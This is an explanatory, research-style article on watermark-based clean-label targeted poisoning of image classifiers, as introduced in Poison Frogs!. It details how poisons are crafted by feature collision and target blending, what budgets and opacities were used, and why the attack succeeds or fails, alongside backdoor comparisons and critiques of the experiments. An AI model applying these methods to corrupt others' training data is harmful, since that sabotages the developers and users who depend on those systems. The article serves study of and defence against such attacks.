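# Watermarking-based targeted poisoning of image classifiers and the defences against it

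## Targeted poisoning and the terms used to describe it

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker adds a small number of altered examples to a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained system gets one particular input wrong, in a way the attacker chose beforehand, but handles everything else normally. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a form of the attack for image classifiers in which the added examples are ordinary, correctly labelled pictures with a faint copy of the image to be misclassified, called a watermark, blended into them. In one of the paper's examples, the added pictures show frogs, the watermark shows an airplane, and the attacker wants the network to classify that particular airplane as a frog.

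### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this research are mostly neural networks, which pass the pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer uses adjustable parameters called weights to turn the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. To train the network, a developer runs labelled pictures through it and measures the errors with a loss function. The training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes through the whole collection many times. Afterwards, the developer tests the network on pictures that were not used in training. CIFAR-10, a dataset used throughout the poisoning literature, has 50,000 small training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes, including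 frogs and airplanes.

Gradient descent lowers the loss on whatever the training set contains, including doctored pictures and false labels. This is mainly a risk for developers who don't take all their own photographs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes dataset builders who collect their data from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. An outsider can post a picture online and wait for a scraper to collect it, or send it directly to a service that learns from its users.

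The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. Those activations are a list of numbers representing the picture, 2,048 of them in InceptionV3, a widely used network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked. The list can be read as the coordinates of a point in the network's feature space. Pictures of the same class tend to cluster there, so flat boundaries are enough to separate the classes. But pictures that look alike are not always close together in feature space. A change to the pixels that no person would notice may move a picture far across it, so a poison can look like one class and lie next to a member of another, which is called a feature collision.

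### Three training regimes

The attacker's task depends heavily on how much of the network the developer retrains. In transfer learning, as poisoning researchers mostly use the term, the developer takes a network trained by someone else on a large dataset, freezes every layer except the last, and trains a new last layer for their own task. This works with limited data, and Shafahi and colleagues describe it as common in industry. Because the frozen layers don't change, the feature space doesn't either, so an attacker who downloads the same public network can work out where any picture will lie in that space before the developer trains anything.

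End-to-end training updates all the layers, so the feature space changes as the network learns, and a poison that was close to the target at the start may no longer be close by the end. The developer can start from pretrained weights, which is called a warm start, or from random ones. With random weights, there is no useful feature space yet, so the attacker can only estimate one by training a substitute network.

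Papers use "fine-tuning" in two conflicting senses. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) contrasts fine-tuned networks with fixed feature extractors, so there the word means training more than the last layer. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, uses it for training with the feature extractor frozen. A success rate reported "under fine-tuning" can therefore describe either the frozen case, which is the easiest for the attacker, or a much harder one.

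Watermarking belongs to the warm-start setting, in which training starts from pretrained weights and updates every layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested it this way on a small network. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do not test this setting. They either train from random weights or train only the last layer of an otherwise frozen network, and they run the feature-collision attack only in the frozen setting. Their results, though a good guide to current attacks, are therefore an imperfect guide to watermarked poisons.

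### Indiscriminate attacks, altered test images and backdoors

Cinà and colleagues illustrate the main kinds of poisoning with a classifier that reads street signs. An indiscriminate attack aims to make it fail broadly, so that it mistakes stop signs in general for speed limit signs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it. A targeted attack aims to make the classifier misread a single stop sign. It still reads the others correctly, and its accuracy on test images barely changes, so the developer has no obvious reason to look for a problem.

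An attacker can also fool a trained classifier without touching its training, by adding a small, carefully computed disturbance to the test image. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the attack is called evasion. Evasion requires access to the test image. Shafahi and colleagues mention a face-recognition camera at a staffed security desk, where an attacker cannot alter the image, and a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails but cannot edit them. Poisoning still works in such cases because the attacker tampers with the training data beforehand.

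Backdoors are the attacks most easily confused with targeted poisoning, because both rely on planted training examples. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a small patch or a pair of sunglasses, adds it to the planted pictures, and later shows the network a picture with the same trigger. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and test data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, distinguish the two attacks by the set of test inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, which is a single unmodified input for a targeted attack and every possible input with the trigger for a backdoor.

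With watermarks, the confusion arises because an earlier backdoor attack also blended one image faintly into others. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) mixed a Hello Kitty cartoon or a random pattern into face photographs and labelled the results with the name of the person they wanted to impersonate. In their experiments, 115 such pictures could be enough for the attack to work more than 80% of the time. However, they had to blend the pattern in again at test time, preferably more strongly. Shafahi and colleagues also use blending, but without a trigger. They blend the target image itself into the poisons and leave the target unaltered when it is given to the classifier.

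### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker in *Poison Frogs!* wants the trained network to misclassify one test image, the target, as a particular class. The attacker starts with pictures from that class, called base images, and alters them to make the poisons. An attempt succeeds only if the network gives the target the base images' label; any other wrong label counts as a failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

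Xu and colleagues write the attacker's task as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{D_p}\ \ell\big((x_t, y_p), w_*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w}\ \ell(D_{tr}, w)$$

Here $x_t$ is the target, $y_p$ the label the attacker wants for it, $D_p$ the set of poisons, $D_{tr}$ the whole training set including the poisons, and $\ell$ the loss. In the inner problem, the developer finds weights $w_*$ that fit the training set. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisons so that those weights also fit the target with its false label. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a large network, because each change to a poison affects the target only through a complete training run. Practical attacks use substitutes that take less computation, including the feature collision and the watermark blend.

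Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and its weights but has not seen the victim's training data, which is a gray-box attack in NIST's scheme. They justify this assumption by noting that many developers build on the same few public networks. Xu and colleagues assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker also knows the clean training data and the training scheme, arguing that a defender should prepare for the strongest opponent. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the model or its training data.

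A watermarking attacker must have a copy of the target image to blend into the poisons. Cinà and colleagues found that knowing the test samples in advance is crucial for some attacks, though earlier work rarely mentioned this assumption. If the victim's camera takes a new photograph each time, under different light and from a different angle, the poisons contain another picture of the same object. Success against that exact picture does not prove that the attack will work on a new one.

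Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the pictures. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, distinguish an attacker who knows those choices in advance from a weaker one who must commit to the poisons before the developer makes those choices. Experiments mostly resemble the weaker case. Xu and colleagues, for example, count successes over eight training runs from different random weights when they train from scratch.

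The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker controls. Shafahi and colleagues used about 50 watermarked poisons, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training pictures. Xu and colleagues typically allow 1%, or 500 pictures when they train on the full dataset, and Han and colleagues also plant 500. Researchers now test defences against attacks about ten times as large as the original. To show what is feasible outside the laboratory, Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others on LAION-400M, a collection of links to images on the web. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the collection by buying expired domains that it still pointed to. That is 40,000 of its 400 million pictures, a smaller share than in any of these experiments.

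Budgets of the same size can still permit different things. Gao and colleagues define several attackers, each with a budget of b examples:

- An adding attacker inserts up to b new examples and leaves the originals alone.
- A removing attacker deletes up to b examples.
- A replacing attacker swaps up to b examples for arbitrary others, so the training set keeps its size.
- A label-flipping attacker changes the labels of up to b examples and leaves the pictures as they are.

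They also define an attacker who may delete up to b examples and then insert up to b others, and they regard this as essentially equal in power to replacing. Label-flipping is a special case of replacing, since an image with a new label is a different example. Researchers still study label-flipping. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who can change only labels, does not know the loss function or the training procedure, and wants one test point, absent from the training data, to receive a chosen label.

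Shafahi and colleagues' attacker adds poisons to the training set, while Xu and colleagues' and Han and colleagues' attackers replace existing pictures with poisons. The distinction probably changes little in an experiment with a few dozen poisons among tens of thousands of pictures, but it matters for proofs. Gao and colleagues define the attacker who adds pictures as free to add any picture with any label. A guarantee against that attacker therefore also covers watermarked poisons, but a defence that stops watermarked poisons in an experiment may well fail against the same number of more harmful ones.

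### Clean labels

An attacker who can choose the labels does not need watermarks. The simplest targeted attack is to put the target itself into the training set under the wrong label. A network with enough weights to fit all its training examples will learn that label and return it when given the same picture at test time. NIST gives this as the reason researchers mostly study targeted attacks in which the attacker does not control the labels. Chen and colleagues carried out nearly this attack. They added five copies of one face photograph, each with slight random noise, to a training set of around 600,000 pictures under another person's name, which was enough for the attack to succeed. They classed this as a backdoor, although the only trigger is the face itself.

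The attack fails when a human annotator or, for malware samples, a set of antivirus programs assigns the labels instead of the attacker. An annotator who sees an airplane labels it "airplane", so the attacker has given the victim a correctly labelled copy of the picture that was supposed to fool it. In a clean-label attack, every poison carries the label that an honest labeller would give it, so this labelling step does not stop the attack.

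Definitions of clean-label poisoning differ on how visible the change to the picture may be. Xu and colleagues require it to be imperceptible. Shafahi and colleagues set a looser condition, that the poison appear correctly labelled to an expert observer. A 30% overlay can shift a pixel by as much as 76 of its 255 brightness steps, but a frog with a faint airplane across it is still correctly labelled as a frog. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, lists "watermarking attacks" and "clean-label attacks" as separate categories because people can spot the overlay more easily as it grows stronger. Annotators do not seem to be a strong safeguard under either definition. Han and colleagues report that 48 professionals who inspected 16 kinds of attack missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the picture and kept the label, though they may catch visible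 overlays more often than that group-wide figure suggests.

"Watermark" also means a mark of ownership on data. In *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025), the people who release a poisoned dataset embed a hidden signal so that authorised users with the right key can tell that it is poisoned. The watermark in *Poison Frogs!* is part of the attack itself, not a signal to anyone.

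At full opacity, the watermark attack becomes the simplest attack, in which the poison is the target image under a false label. Any annotator would correct that label. At zero opacity, the poison is an unmodified base image and doesn't help the attacker. The attacker therefore needs an opacity high enough for the target to influence the network, but low enough that an annotator still gives the poison the base image's label.

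## Making one poison image that collides with the target

Shafahi and colleagues use a watermark and also make each poison collide with the target in feature space. When the developer trains only the last layer, one colliding poison is enough, even without a watermark.

### The objective and the algorithm

The attacker looks for the image $p$ that solves

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

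Here $t$ is the target, $b$ is the base image, and $f(x)$ is the position of an image $x$ in feature space. $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared differences. The first term is small when the candidate is close to the target in feature space. The second is small when its pixels are close to those of the base image, so that an annotator still sees a dog and labels it as one. The attacker chooses $\beta$. A large $\beta$ keeps the candidate's pixels closer to the base image but may leave it further from the target in feature space.

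Neither the victim's training data nor the final layer appears in this formula, so the attacker can do without both.

The algorithm starts from the base image and repeats two steps. The forward step computes which small change to the pixels would bring the features towards the target's fastest, and makes a little of that change. If $\hat{x}_i$ is the result and $\lambda$ the step size, the backward step then computes

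$$x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, b}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

which is a weighted average of the altered picture and the original base image. With $\lambda\beta = 0.01$, for instance, each backward step would undo about 1% of the accumulated change.

Shafahi and colleagues attribute such collisions to the complexity and nonlinearity of $f$. Another probable cause is that InceptionV3 reduces a photograph's hundreds of thousands of pixel values to 2,048 features, so many different pictures must have nearly the same features. Base images of higher resolution needed fewer iterations, which is consistent with this.

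The objective doesn't require the changes to resemble the target, but sometimes they do. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) required the collision to hold in several networks at once, and the target fish's tail, or nearly the whole fish, appeared in their poisoned pictures of hooks.

### Why the target follows the poison

With two classes, the last layer amounts to a single score, $s(x) = w \cdot f(x) + c$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $c$ a constant. Say that a positive score means "dog" and a negative one "fish", and that the target is a fish. A network trained on clean data would take the poison for a fish, because that is where its features lie. Once the poison is in the training set with the label "dog", training moves the boundary until the poison's score is positive. The target is not in the training set, so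 the loss doesn't rise if its score becomes positive as well. And the two scores cannot differ by much:

$$|s(p) - s(t)| \le \|w\| \cdot \|f(p) - f(t)\|$$

Dividing by $\|w\|$ turns the scores into distances from the boundary. The poison's distance is called its margin. If the target is closer to the poison than the poison is to the boundary, both must get the same label. Zhu and colleagues give this as the condition for success. The attacker can make the distance between the poison and the target small, but the margin depends on the training and on the other images.

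A feature space with two coordinates is enough to show this. Suppose all the training pictures lie on the horizontal axis, with dogs at −2 and further left, and fish at 2 and further right. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, here on the vertical line through 0. The target is a fish at (1.6, 3), which the SVM classifies correctly. The attacker adds a poison image at (1, 3), 0.6 away from the target, and the annotator labels it "dog".

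The old boundary would put the poison on the wrong side. The boundary with the widest margin is now the diagonal where both coordinates are equal, a rotation of 45 degrees. Every training picture is on the correct side of it, and the poison has a margin of about 1.41. The target is only 0.6 from the poison, so it is on the dog side too.

One more training picture can spoil the attack. For example, adding another fish at (2, 6) doesn't change the clean classifier, but once the poison is added, the widest-margin boundary is the vertical line through 1.5. The poison is classified as a dog with a margin of only 0.5, while the target, at 1.6, is still classified as a fish, even though the poison is the training picture nearest to it. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar failure with two poisons. They also prove a result which implies that a single poison is guaranteed to work on every linear classifier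 that gives the poison its assigned label only if the poison and the target have exactly the same features. Otherwise, the attack depends on which boundary the training finds.

The attack also depends on the feature layers staying fixed. When training updates all the layers, the network can move the poison's features back among those of the dogs instead of moving the decision boundary, so a single poison fails.

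### The dog-versus-fish experiment

Shafahi and colleagues tested the one-poison attack on an InceptionV3 network with every layer frozen except the last. They trained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 900 ImageNet pictures of each. After removing duplicates of the training pictures, they had 1,099 test pictures, 698 of dogs and 401 of fish, and used each in turn as the target. The base images also came from the test set, so the attacker did not need to use the victim's own pictures.

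For each target, they ran the algorithm for up to 1,000 iterations, or until the poison image was less than 3 units from the target in feature space. They chose 3 because no two training pictures were closer together than that. Then they added the one poison image to the 1,800 clean pictures and trained the last layer from random weights for 100 epochs (passes through the data).

All 1,099 attempts succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. The clean classifier had an accuracy of 99.5%, so it must already have misclassified five or six of the targets, too few to affect the success rate much. Poisoning lowered the accuracy by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst. In this test set, 0.2% is about two pictures, and one of them may be the target itself.

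An attack that needs only one poison image matters most where each person can contribute only one picture. The University of Maryland's web page about the research, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), gives the example of an employee who submits a poisoned photo when a company asks its employees for one to use in its face-recognition system.

Shafahi and colleagues measured the angle between the weight vectors of the clean and the poisoned classifier. The angle averaged 23 degrees, and most of the rotation happened in the first epoch. They take this as confirmation that the decision boundary rotates to include the poison and, with it, the target, and as a sign that the attack may work even if the victim trains with poorly chosen settings.

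The explanation is plausible, but the 23-degree rotation is weaker evidence for it than it seems. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked why the angle is relevant in a high-dimensional space. Two classifiers trained on the same clean pictures from different random weights would also differ by some angle, and without knowing that angle, it is hard to say how much of the rotation the poison caused. The 1,099 changed labels are much better evidence that the attack works.

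### The comparison with influence functions

The network, the dog-versus-fish task and the idea of attacking through a single training picture all come from *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017). An influence function estimates how the loss on one test picture would change if one training picture changed slightly. It uses the first and second derivatives of the loss at the trained weights, so it doesn't need a full training run for every possible change. Koh and Liang altered a training picture in the direction that most increased the loss on the target, retrained the last layer, and repeated this up to 100 times.

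Their clean classifier labelled 591 of 600 test pictures correctly. By altering one of the 1,800 training pictures, they flipped the labels it gave to 335 of those 591, or 57%. Altering two raised the share to 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Shafahi and colleagues compare the 57% with their own 100%.

The comparison favours feature collision more than it should. Koh and Liang modified a picture that was already in the training set, whereas Shafahi and colleagues added a new one. The permitted changes also differed, and another of the NIPS reviewers said that this was not "an apples-to-apples comparison". In response, the final paper adds an experiment in which no pixel value could move by more than 2 steps out of 255, and the success rate was still 100%. Shafahi and colleagues describe this limit as the one Koh and Liang used, but Koh and Liang's rule was stricter. It required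 the altered picture to be identical to the original once its pixel values were rounded to whole steps. Feature collision was therefore still allowed larger changes, though it is hard to believe that this accounts for the whole gap.

The looser limit is also more realistic. Saving an image as an ordinary file would erase any change that disappears on rounding, so Koh and Liang's attacker needs a victim who stores images at higher precision. Their attacker also needs the training data.

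### More weights than training pictures

Shafahi and colleagues warn that 100% success is not generally possible in transfer learning. They attribute their own result to the last layer having 2,048 weights to adjust and only 1,801 training pictures to fit, including the poison. They argue that with more unknowns than equations, the classifier is certain to fit every picture, as long as there are no duplicates. Strictly, the feature lists must also be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In practice, though, the classifier labelled every training picture correctly in all their runs, with a training loss below 0.00001.

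A little linear algebra shows why this helps the attacker. Split the target's features into two parts,

$$f(t) = u + r$$

where $u$ is a weighted sum of the clean training pictures' features and $r$ is perpendicular to all of them. The 1,800 clean pictures cover at most 1,800 of the 2,048 dimensions, so almost any new picture will have some remainder $r$. Changing the weights $w$ along $r$ leaves the score of every clean training picture exactly as it was, but changes the target's score. A poison that nearly coincides with the target has nearly the same remainder. The classifier can therefore learn the poison's label without giving up any part of its fit to the clean data.

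The classifier's output on other test pictures changes only to the extent that their features also point along $r$, which may be why the boundary could turn so far with so little loss of accuracy. Koh and Liang similarly explain that their own attack pushes the training picture in a direction in which the data vary little, and that the model overfits in that direction. They expected the attack to get harder with more training examples.

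Shafahi and colleagues also tried three classes, adding 900 cat pictures to the dogs and fish. They attacked 100 randomly chosen targets and succeeded every time, with 96.4% accuracy on clean test pictures. They suggest that extra classes can even help the attacker, because each one adds 2,048 weights. This seems to overstate the benefit, since each picture also adds more conditions now that its own class must outscore two others. With 2,701 pictures in 2,048 dimensions, an exact fit is no longer guaranteed for every possible labelling. The classifier still fitted all the pictures, so the attack seems to need the classifier to fit the poison, but not a proof in advance that it will.

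*Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether a learner that fits its training data exactly has this weakness depends on how it chooses among the classifiers that fit. The paper assumes that at least one classifier available to the learner labels everything correctly, and that the attacker may add any number of correctly labelled examples. The attacker can then change the label of a test point only if the classifiers that fit the clean data disagree about it. This condition rules out very few attacks in the dog-versus-fish experiment, because some of those classifiers label any picture with a remainder $r$ "dog" and others label it "fish".

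To illustrate the difference, they use a learner that must find an interval of positive points between 0 and 1, when all the points are actually negative. One rule picks the longest interval that contains no negative example. An attacker can add negative examples everywhere except around the target until the gap there is the longest, and the rule then labels the target positive. This works for practically every target. Another rule picks the shortest interval consistent with the data. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but this one predicts no positives, and no correctly labelled example can change that.

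SVMs do badly by this standard. Blum and colleagues construct a case with a clear gap between the classes in which a single correctly labelled poison is enough for the attack. The number of clean examples needed for protection in this case grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions, their bound implies that an attacker could still flip more than 5% of test points, on average, after the SVM had seen 230,000 clean examples. This is a worst case built for a proof, and real image features are presumably less vulnerable.

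A learner that is free to misfit a few examples could leave the poison on the wrong side of the boundary, and the target would then keep its label. A penalty on large weights makes this more likely but does not guarantee it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one poison can plant a backdoor in a linear classifier trained with such a penalty, provided that the poison's input vector has a large enough magnitude. The magnitude that the proof requires grows with the number of clean examples and with how much they overlap with the poison's direction. The backdoor attacker can pick that direction at random and make the poison as large as necessary, because a trigger added to the test input causes the misclassification. A feature-collision attacker cannot do this, since the poison has to lie next to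 a target that the attacker cannot alter.

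## Watermarking many poison images when the whole network is retrained

A single colliding poison fails when the developer retrains every layer. Shafahi and colleagues made the attack work in that setting by using dozens of poisons and blending the target into each.

### Why one collision fails

Their test network was a scaled-down AlexNet with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges, followed by three fully connected layers. They first trained it on clean CIFAR-10 pictures for 200 epochs, after which it correctly classified every training picture but only 74.5% of the test pictures. They then added the poison and retrained all the layers from those weights for ten epochs, at a very low learning rate so that each update changed the weights only slightly. They kept the network small because they had to retrain it for each of hundreds of attempts.

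The single-poison test used an airplane as the target and a frog as the base image. After 12,000 iterations of the collision algorithm, the poison and the target overlapped in the clean network's feature space. Shafahi and colleagues then retrained the network and plotted the features again. The poison was back among the frogs, the target was still among the airplanes, and the boundary between the two classes had not moved.

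They explain this by how retraining changes the early layers. The collision algorithm finds small pixel changes that those layers process as parts of an airplane. Once the poison is in the training set with the label "frog", training corrects this error, and the pixel changes lose their effect. The target doesn't contain those changes, so the correction doesn't move its features. Training therefore separates the features of the poison and the target, which the attacker had brought together.

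Zhu and colleagues ran into the same obstacle with larger networks and no watermarks. They placed five poisoned ship images around a target frog image in feature space. If the target lies within the shape that the poisons span, every linear classifier that labels the poisons "ship" must also label the target "ship". The attack worked well when the victim trained only the last layer, but almost every attempt failed when the victim retrained all the layers on 500 pictures. None succeeded on ResNet50, even though the attacker had used networks of that design to make the poisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a fully retrained network generalises well enough to tell the ships from the frog despite the poisons.

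The poison images worked much better when they surrounded the target in the feature spaces of several layers at once. The success rate exceeded 60% on every network whose design the attacker had used. This fits the explanation above, because training cannot undo such a poison by correcting the features at only one layer.

### Blending the target into the base images

The watermark gives the poison something in common with the target that training cannot remove so easily. With opacity $\gamma$, target $t$ and base image $b$, the attacker computes

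$$b' = \gamma\, t + (1-\gamma)\, b$$

separately for each pixel and colour. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the target and 100 in the base image, an opacity of 0.3 gives 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130.

The blend $b'$ then replaces the base image in the collision algorithm. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), which repeats the attack to test a filter, describes the attacker picking 50 random images from the base class, blending the target into each, and then optimising each poison, starting from its blend.

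Small optimised pixel changes depend on the network's current weights, and the network can learn to ignore them without losing accuracy. An overlay consists of the target's own shapes and colours. If the early layers stopped responding to a faint wing, the network would probably also get worse at recognising the target and other airplanes as airplanes.

When the training set contains only one watermarked frog, the network can use a feature peculiar to that frog to distinguish it from the target. With 50 different frogs, the network has to learn features that separate all of them from the target while still classifying the target as an airplane. Shafahi and colleagues found that their network often failed to learn such features. Instead, the target's features moved towards those of the frogs along with the poisons' features, and the network classified the target as a frog even though the decision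 boundary had rotated by only a fraction of a degree.

They contrast this with the 23-degree rotation in their dog-versus-fish experiment and conclude that the attack works by a different mechanism in each kind of training. A NIPS reviewer found the evidence for this comparison weak, because the two experiments used different networks and different data, and asked for both kinds of training on CIFAR-10. The training settings also differed. The last layer started from random weights with a learning rate of 0.01 in the dog-versus-fish experiment, but from pretrained weights with a learning rate about 540 times lower in the CIFAR-10 experiment, so the boundary there could hardly have turned far in any case. The plots of the features are better evidence, since they show the target crossing a boundary that stays almost still.

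### What the overlay does in a linear classifier

A simple calculation shows why the overlay alone may not be enough. It is not from Shafahi and colleagues, and it assumes that the classifier's score is a linear function of the pixels, which is not true of a neural network. Let a positive score mean "airplane" and a negative one "frog". The score of a blend is then the same blend of the two scores:

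$$s(b') = \gamma\, s(t) + (1-\gamma)\, s(b)$$

If the frog has a score of −1 and the opacity is 0.3, the poison's score is $0.3\,s(t) - 0.7$. This is negative whenever the target's score is below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. For example, if the target's score is 1, the poison's score is −0.4. The classifier already labels the poison "frog", matching the attacker's label, and labels the target "airplane", so it can fit the whole poisoned training set without changing how it classifies the target.

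If a sigmoid converts scores to probabilities, a score of −1 gives the frog a 73% probability of being a frog, and a score of 2.33 gives the target a 91% probability of being an airplane. The limit is 4 at an opacity of 0.2 and 1 at an opacity of 0.5. It also rises in proportion to the size of the base image's score, so a frog classified with high confidence makes a poison that needs even less correction.

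Adding more poisons doesn't turn this into a guarantee. By Zhu and colleagues' result, the poisons force the false label on the target only if the target is a weighted average of them. Suppose it is, with weights $c_i$ that add up to 1. Then

$$t = \sum_i c_i\big(\gamma\, t + (1-\gamma)\, b_i\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sum_i c_i\, b_i$$

The watermark's opacity cancels out, so the target can be an average of the watermarked frogs only if it is an average of the original frog pictures, which no airplane is. If the poisons are the only pictures a linear classifier has to fit, it can therefore always label every watermarked frog "frog" and the target "airplane".

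Training usually continues after the network gets the labels right, however, and the loss keeps falling as the poisons' scores become more negative. The variety of the base images matters at this stage. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the target and the base images are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. A gradient step on one poison shifts the weights against it, which lowers the target's score by 0.3, the base image's by 0.7 and the poison's by 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, in units of the step size. The target's score therefore falls by about half a point for every point that the poison's score falls. Making 50 poisons from the same base image doesn't change this ratio.

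With 50 different base images, one step on each poison lowers the target's score by 50 × 0.3 = 15, but each base image's score by only 0.7. Each poison's score falls by 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 0.7, or about 5, so the target's score now falls 3 points for every point the poisons' scores fall. Most of the fall in each poison's score comes from the target, because it is the only image that all the poisons share.

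The real effect must be smaller, because frogs resemble one another and the thousands of clean airplanes in the training set push the score of anything airplane-like back up. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) measured such a conflict with coats blended into pictures of dresses. The blends pulled the weights against the clean pictures even without any optimisation, and more strongly at higher opacity.

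### Leaving out one ingredient at a time

Shafahi and colleagues tested whether the attack needs all its parts by targeting one airplane image, which the clean network classified as an airplane with roughly 70% probability. The attack succeeded with 50 optimised and watermarked poisons made from different frogs, and the target moved mostly in the first epoch. The attack failed when they left out any one of the optimisation, the variety of base images or the watermark.

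The linear calculation would lead us to expect the failure without optimisation. A target at 70% is well below the 91% limit for a frog with a score of −1, so the network probably already classified most of the blends as frogs, leaving training little to correct. Optimisation makes the network classify each poison as an airplane, which gives the training algorithm an error to correct. The overlay makes it hard to correct that error without moving the target.

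Shafahi and colleagues compare the result of making all 50 poisons from the same frog to adversarial training, a defence in which the developer trains on altered pictures with correct labels. Training on many altered copies of one frog teaches the network to ignore the alterations. Without a watermark, the 50 poisons presumably failed for the same reason as the single poison, because the network could correct its early layers while still classifying the target correctly.

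These results come from a single target, and even the complete attack fails on many targets, so a failure with one part missing could be partly due to chance. The evidence for the watermark is broader than for the other two parts. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, compared their own attack with this one under the same retraining conditions, with 30 targets for each pair of classes. They report that the earlier attack fails without the 30% watermark.

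Other attacks can succeed without a watermark. Huang and colleagues simulate a few steps of the victim's training and adjust the poisons so that those steps lower the loss on the target with its false label. In the same retraining setting, they reached a success rate of 100% with about 25 poisons, changing no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. Their poisons do not collide with the target. In one successful attack with five poisons, the poisons lay outside the target's class in feature space before retraining, and the target still crossed the boundary. The watermark thus remedies a weakness of feature collision that attacks aimed directly at the outcome of training don't have.

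One of the NIPS reviewers also could not tell why an earlier attack by Suciu and others had succeeded against convolutional networks without watermarks. One possible reason is that it used more poison. According to Shafahi and colleagues, that attack requires poisons to make up at least 12.5% of every batch, the small group of images used for each update of the weights, which would be 16 images in a batch of 128. With 50 poisons among 50,000 clean images, only about one batch of that size in eight contains any poison.

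### How often the attack succeeds

To measure the success rate, Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of poisons from 1 to 70 in steps of about five, and ran 30 attempts at each setting. They drew the targets at random from the test images of one class and the base images from those of another. The targets were either birds, with dogs as base images, or airplanes, with frogs as base images. They tried opacities of 20% and 30%.

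The success rate rose with the number of poisons and was lower at the lower opacity. With 50 poisons, it was about 60% for birds and 53% for airplanes. Shafahi and colleagues then picked the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the least confidence, and attacked each with 50 poisoned frogs at 30% opacity. Of these attacks, 70% succeeded.

These numbers are imprecise. A rate of 60% in 30 attempts, or 18 successes, is compatible with a true rate between about 42% and 75%. The gap between 53% and 70% is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Uncertain targets are plausibly easier to flip, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

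Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, also criticize the wide error bars from 30 attempts. They repeated the experiment 100 times with the same network design, 50 poisons and 30% opacity. The attack succeeded 92% of the time when target and base classes were picked at random, and 80% of the time for airplanes and frogs.

The difference between 53% and 80% is probably too large to be due to chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues retrained the network for 20 epochs instead of ten, and started each attempt from one of ten separately pretrained copies, while the original attempts all started from the same one. Either change could have contributed, but nobody seems to have tested which one did. The original figures probably don't exaggerate how well the attack works under its original conditions.

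Those conditions are unusual, though. The developer trains a network on clean pictures and then trains it again on the same pictures plus the poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that this amounts to letting an attacker tamper with the training set only for the last few epochs, and isn't really transfer learning. It also helps the attacker, because the network already fits every clean picture when retraining starts, so the poisons supply much of the error that is left to correct. More ordinarily, a developer would retrain the network on a different collection, and it would also have a lot to learn from the clean pictures.

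Huang and colleagues tested feature-collision poisons on networks trained from random weights, with dogs as base images and birds as targets, and had no success at any budget. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), collision poisons also gradually lose their effect if the developer retrains the network end to end on new clean data.

### How visible the watermark is

Shafahi and colleagues write that at 30% opacity the overlay is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 pictures, and that an unsuspecting annotator would almost certainly label the poisons as frogs. They find the overlay noticeable at 50%. These are their own judgements, not the results of a test with annotators. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so even clean ones look blurred, and a faint airplane may well be easier to spot in a full-size photograph.

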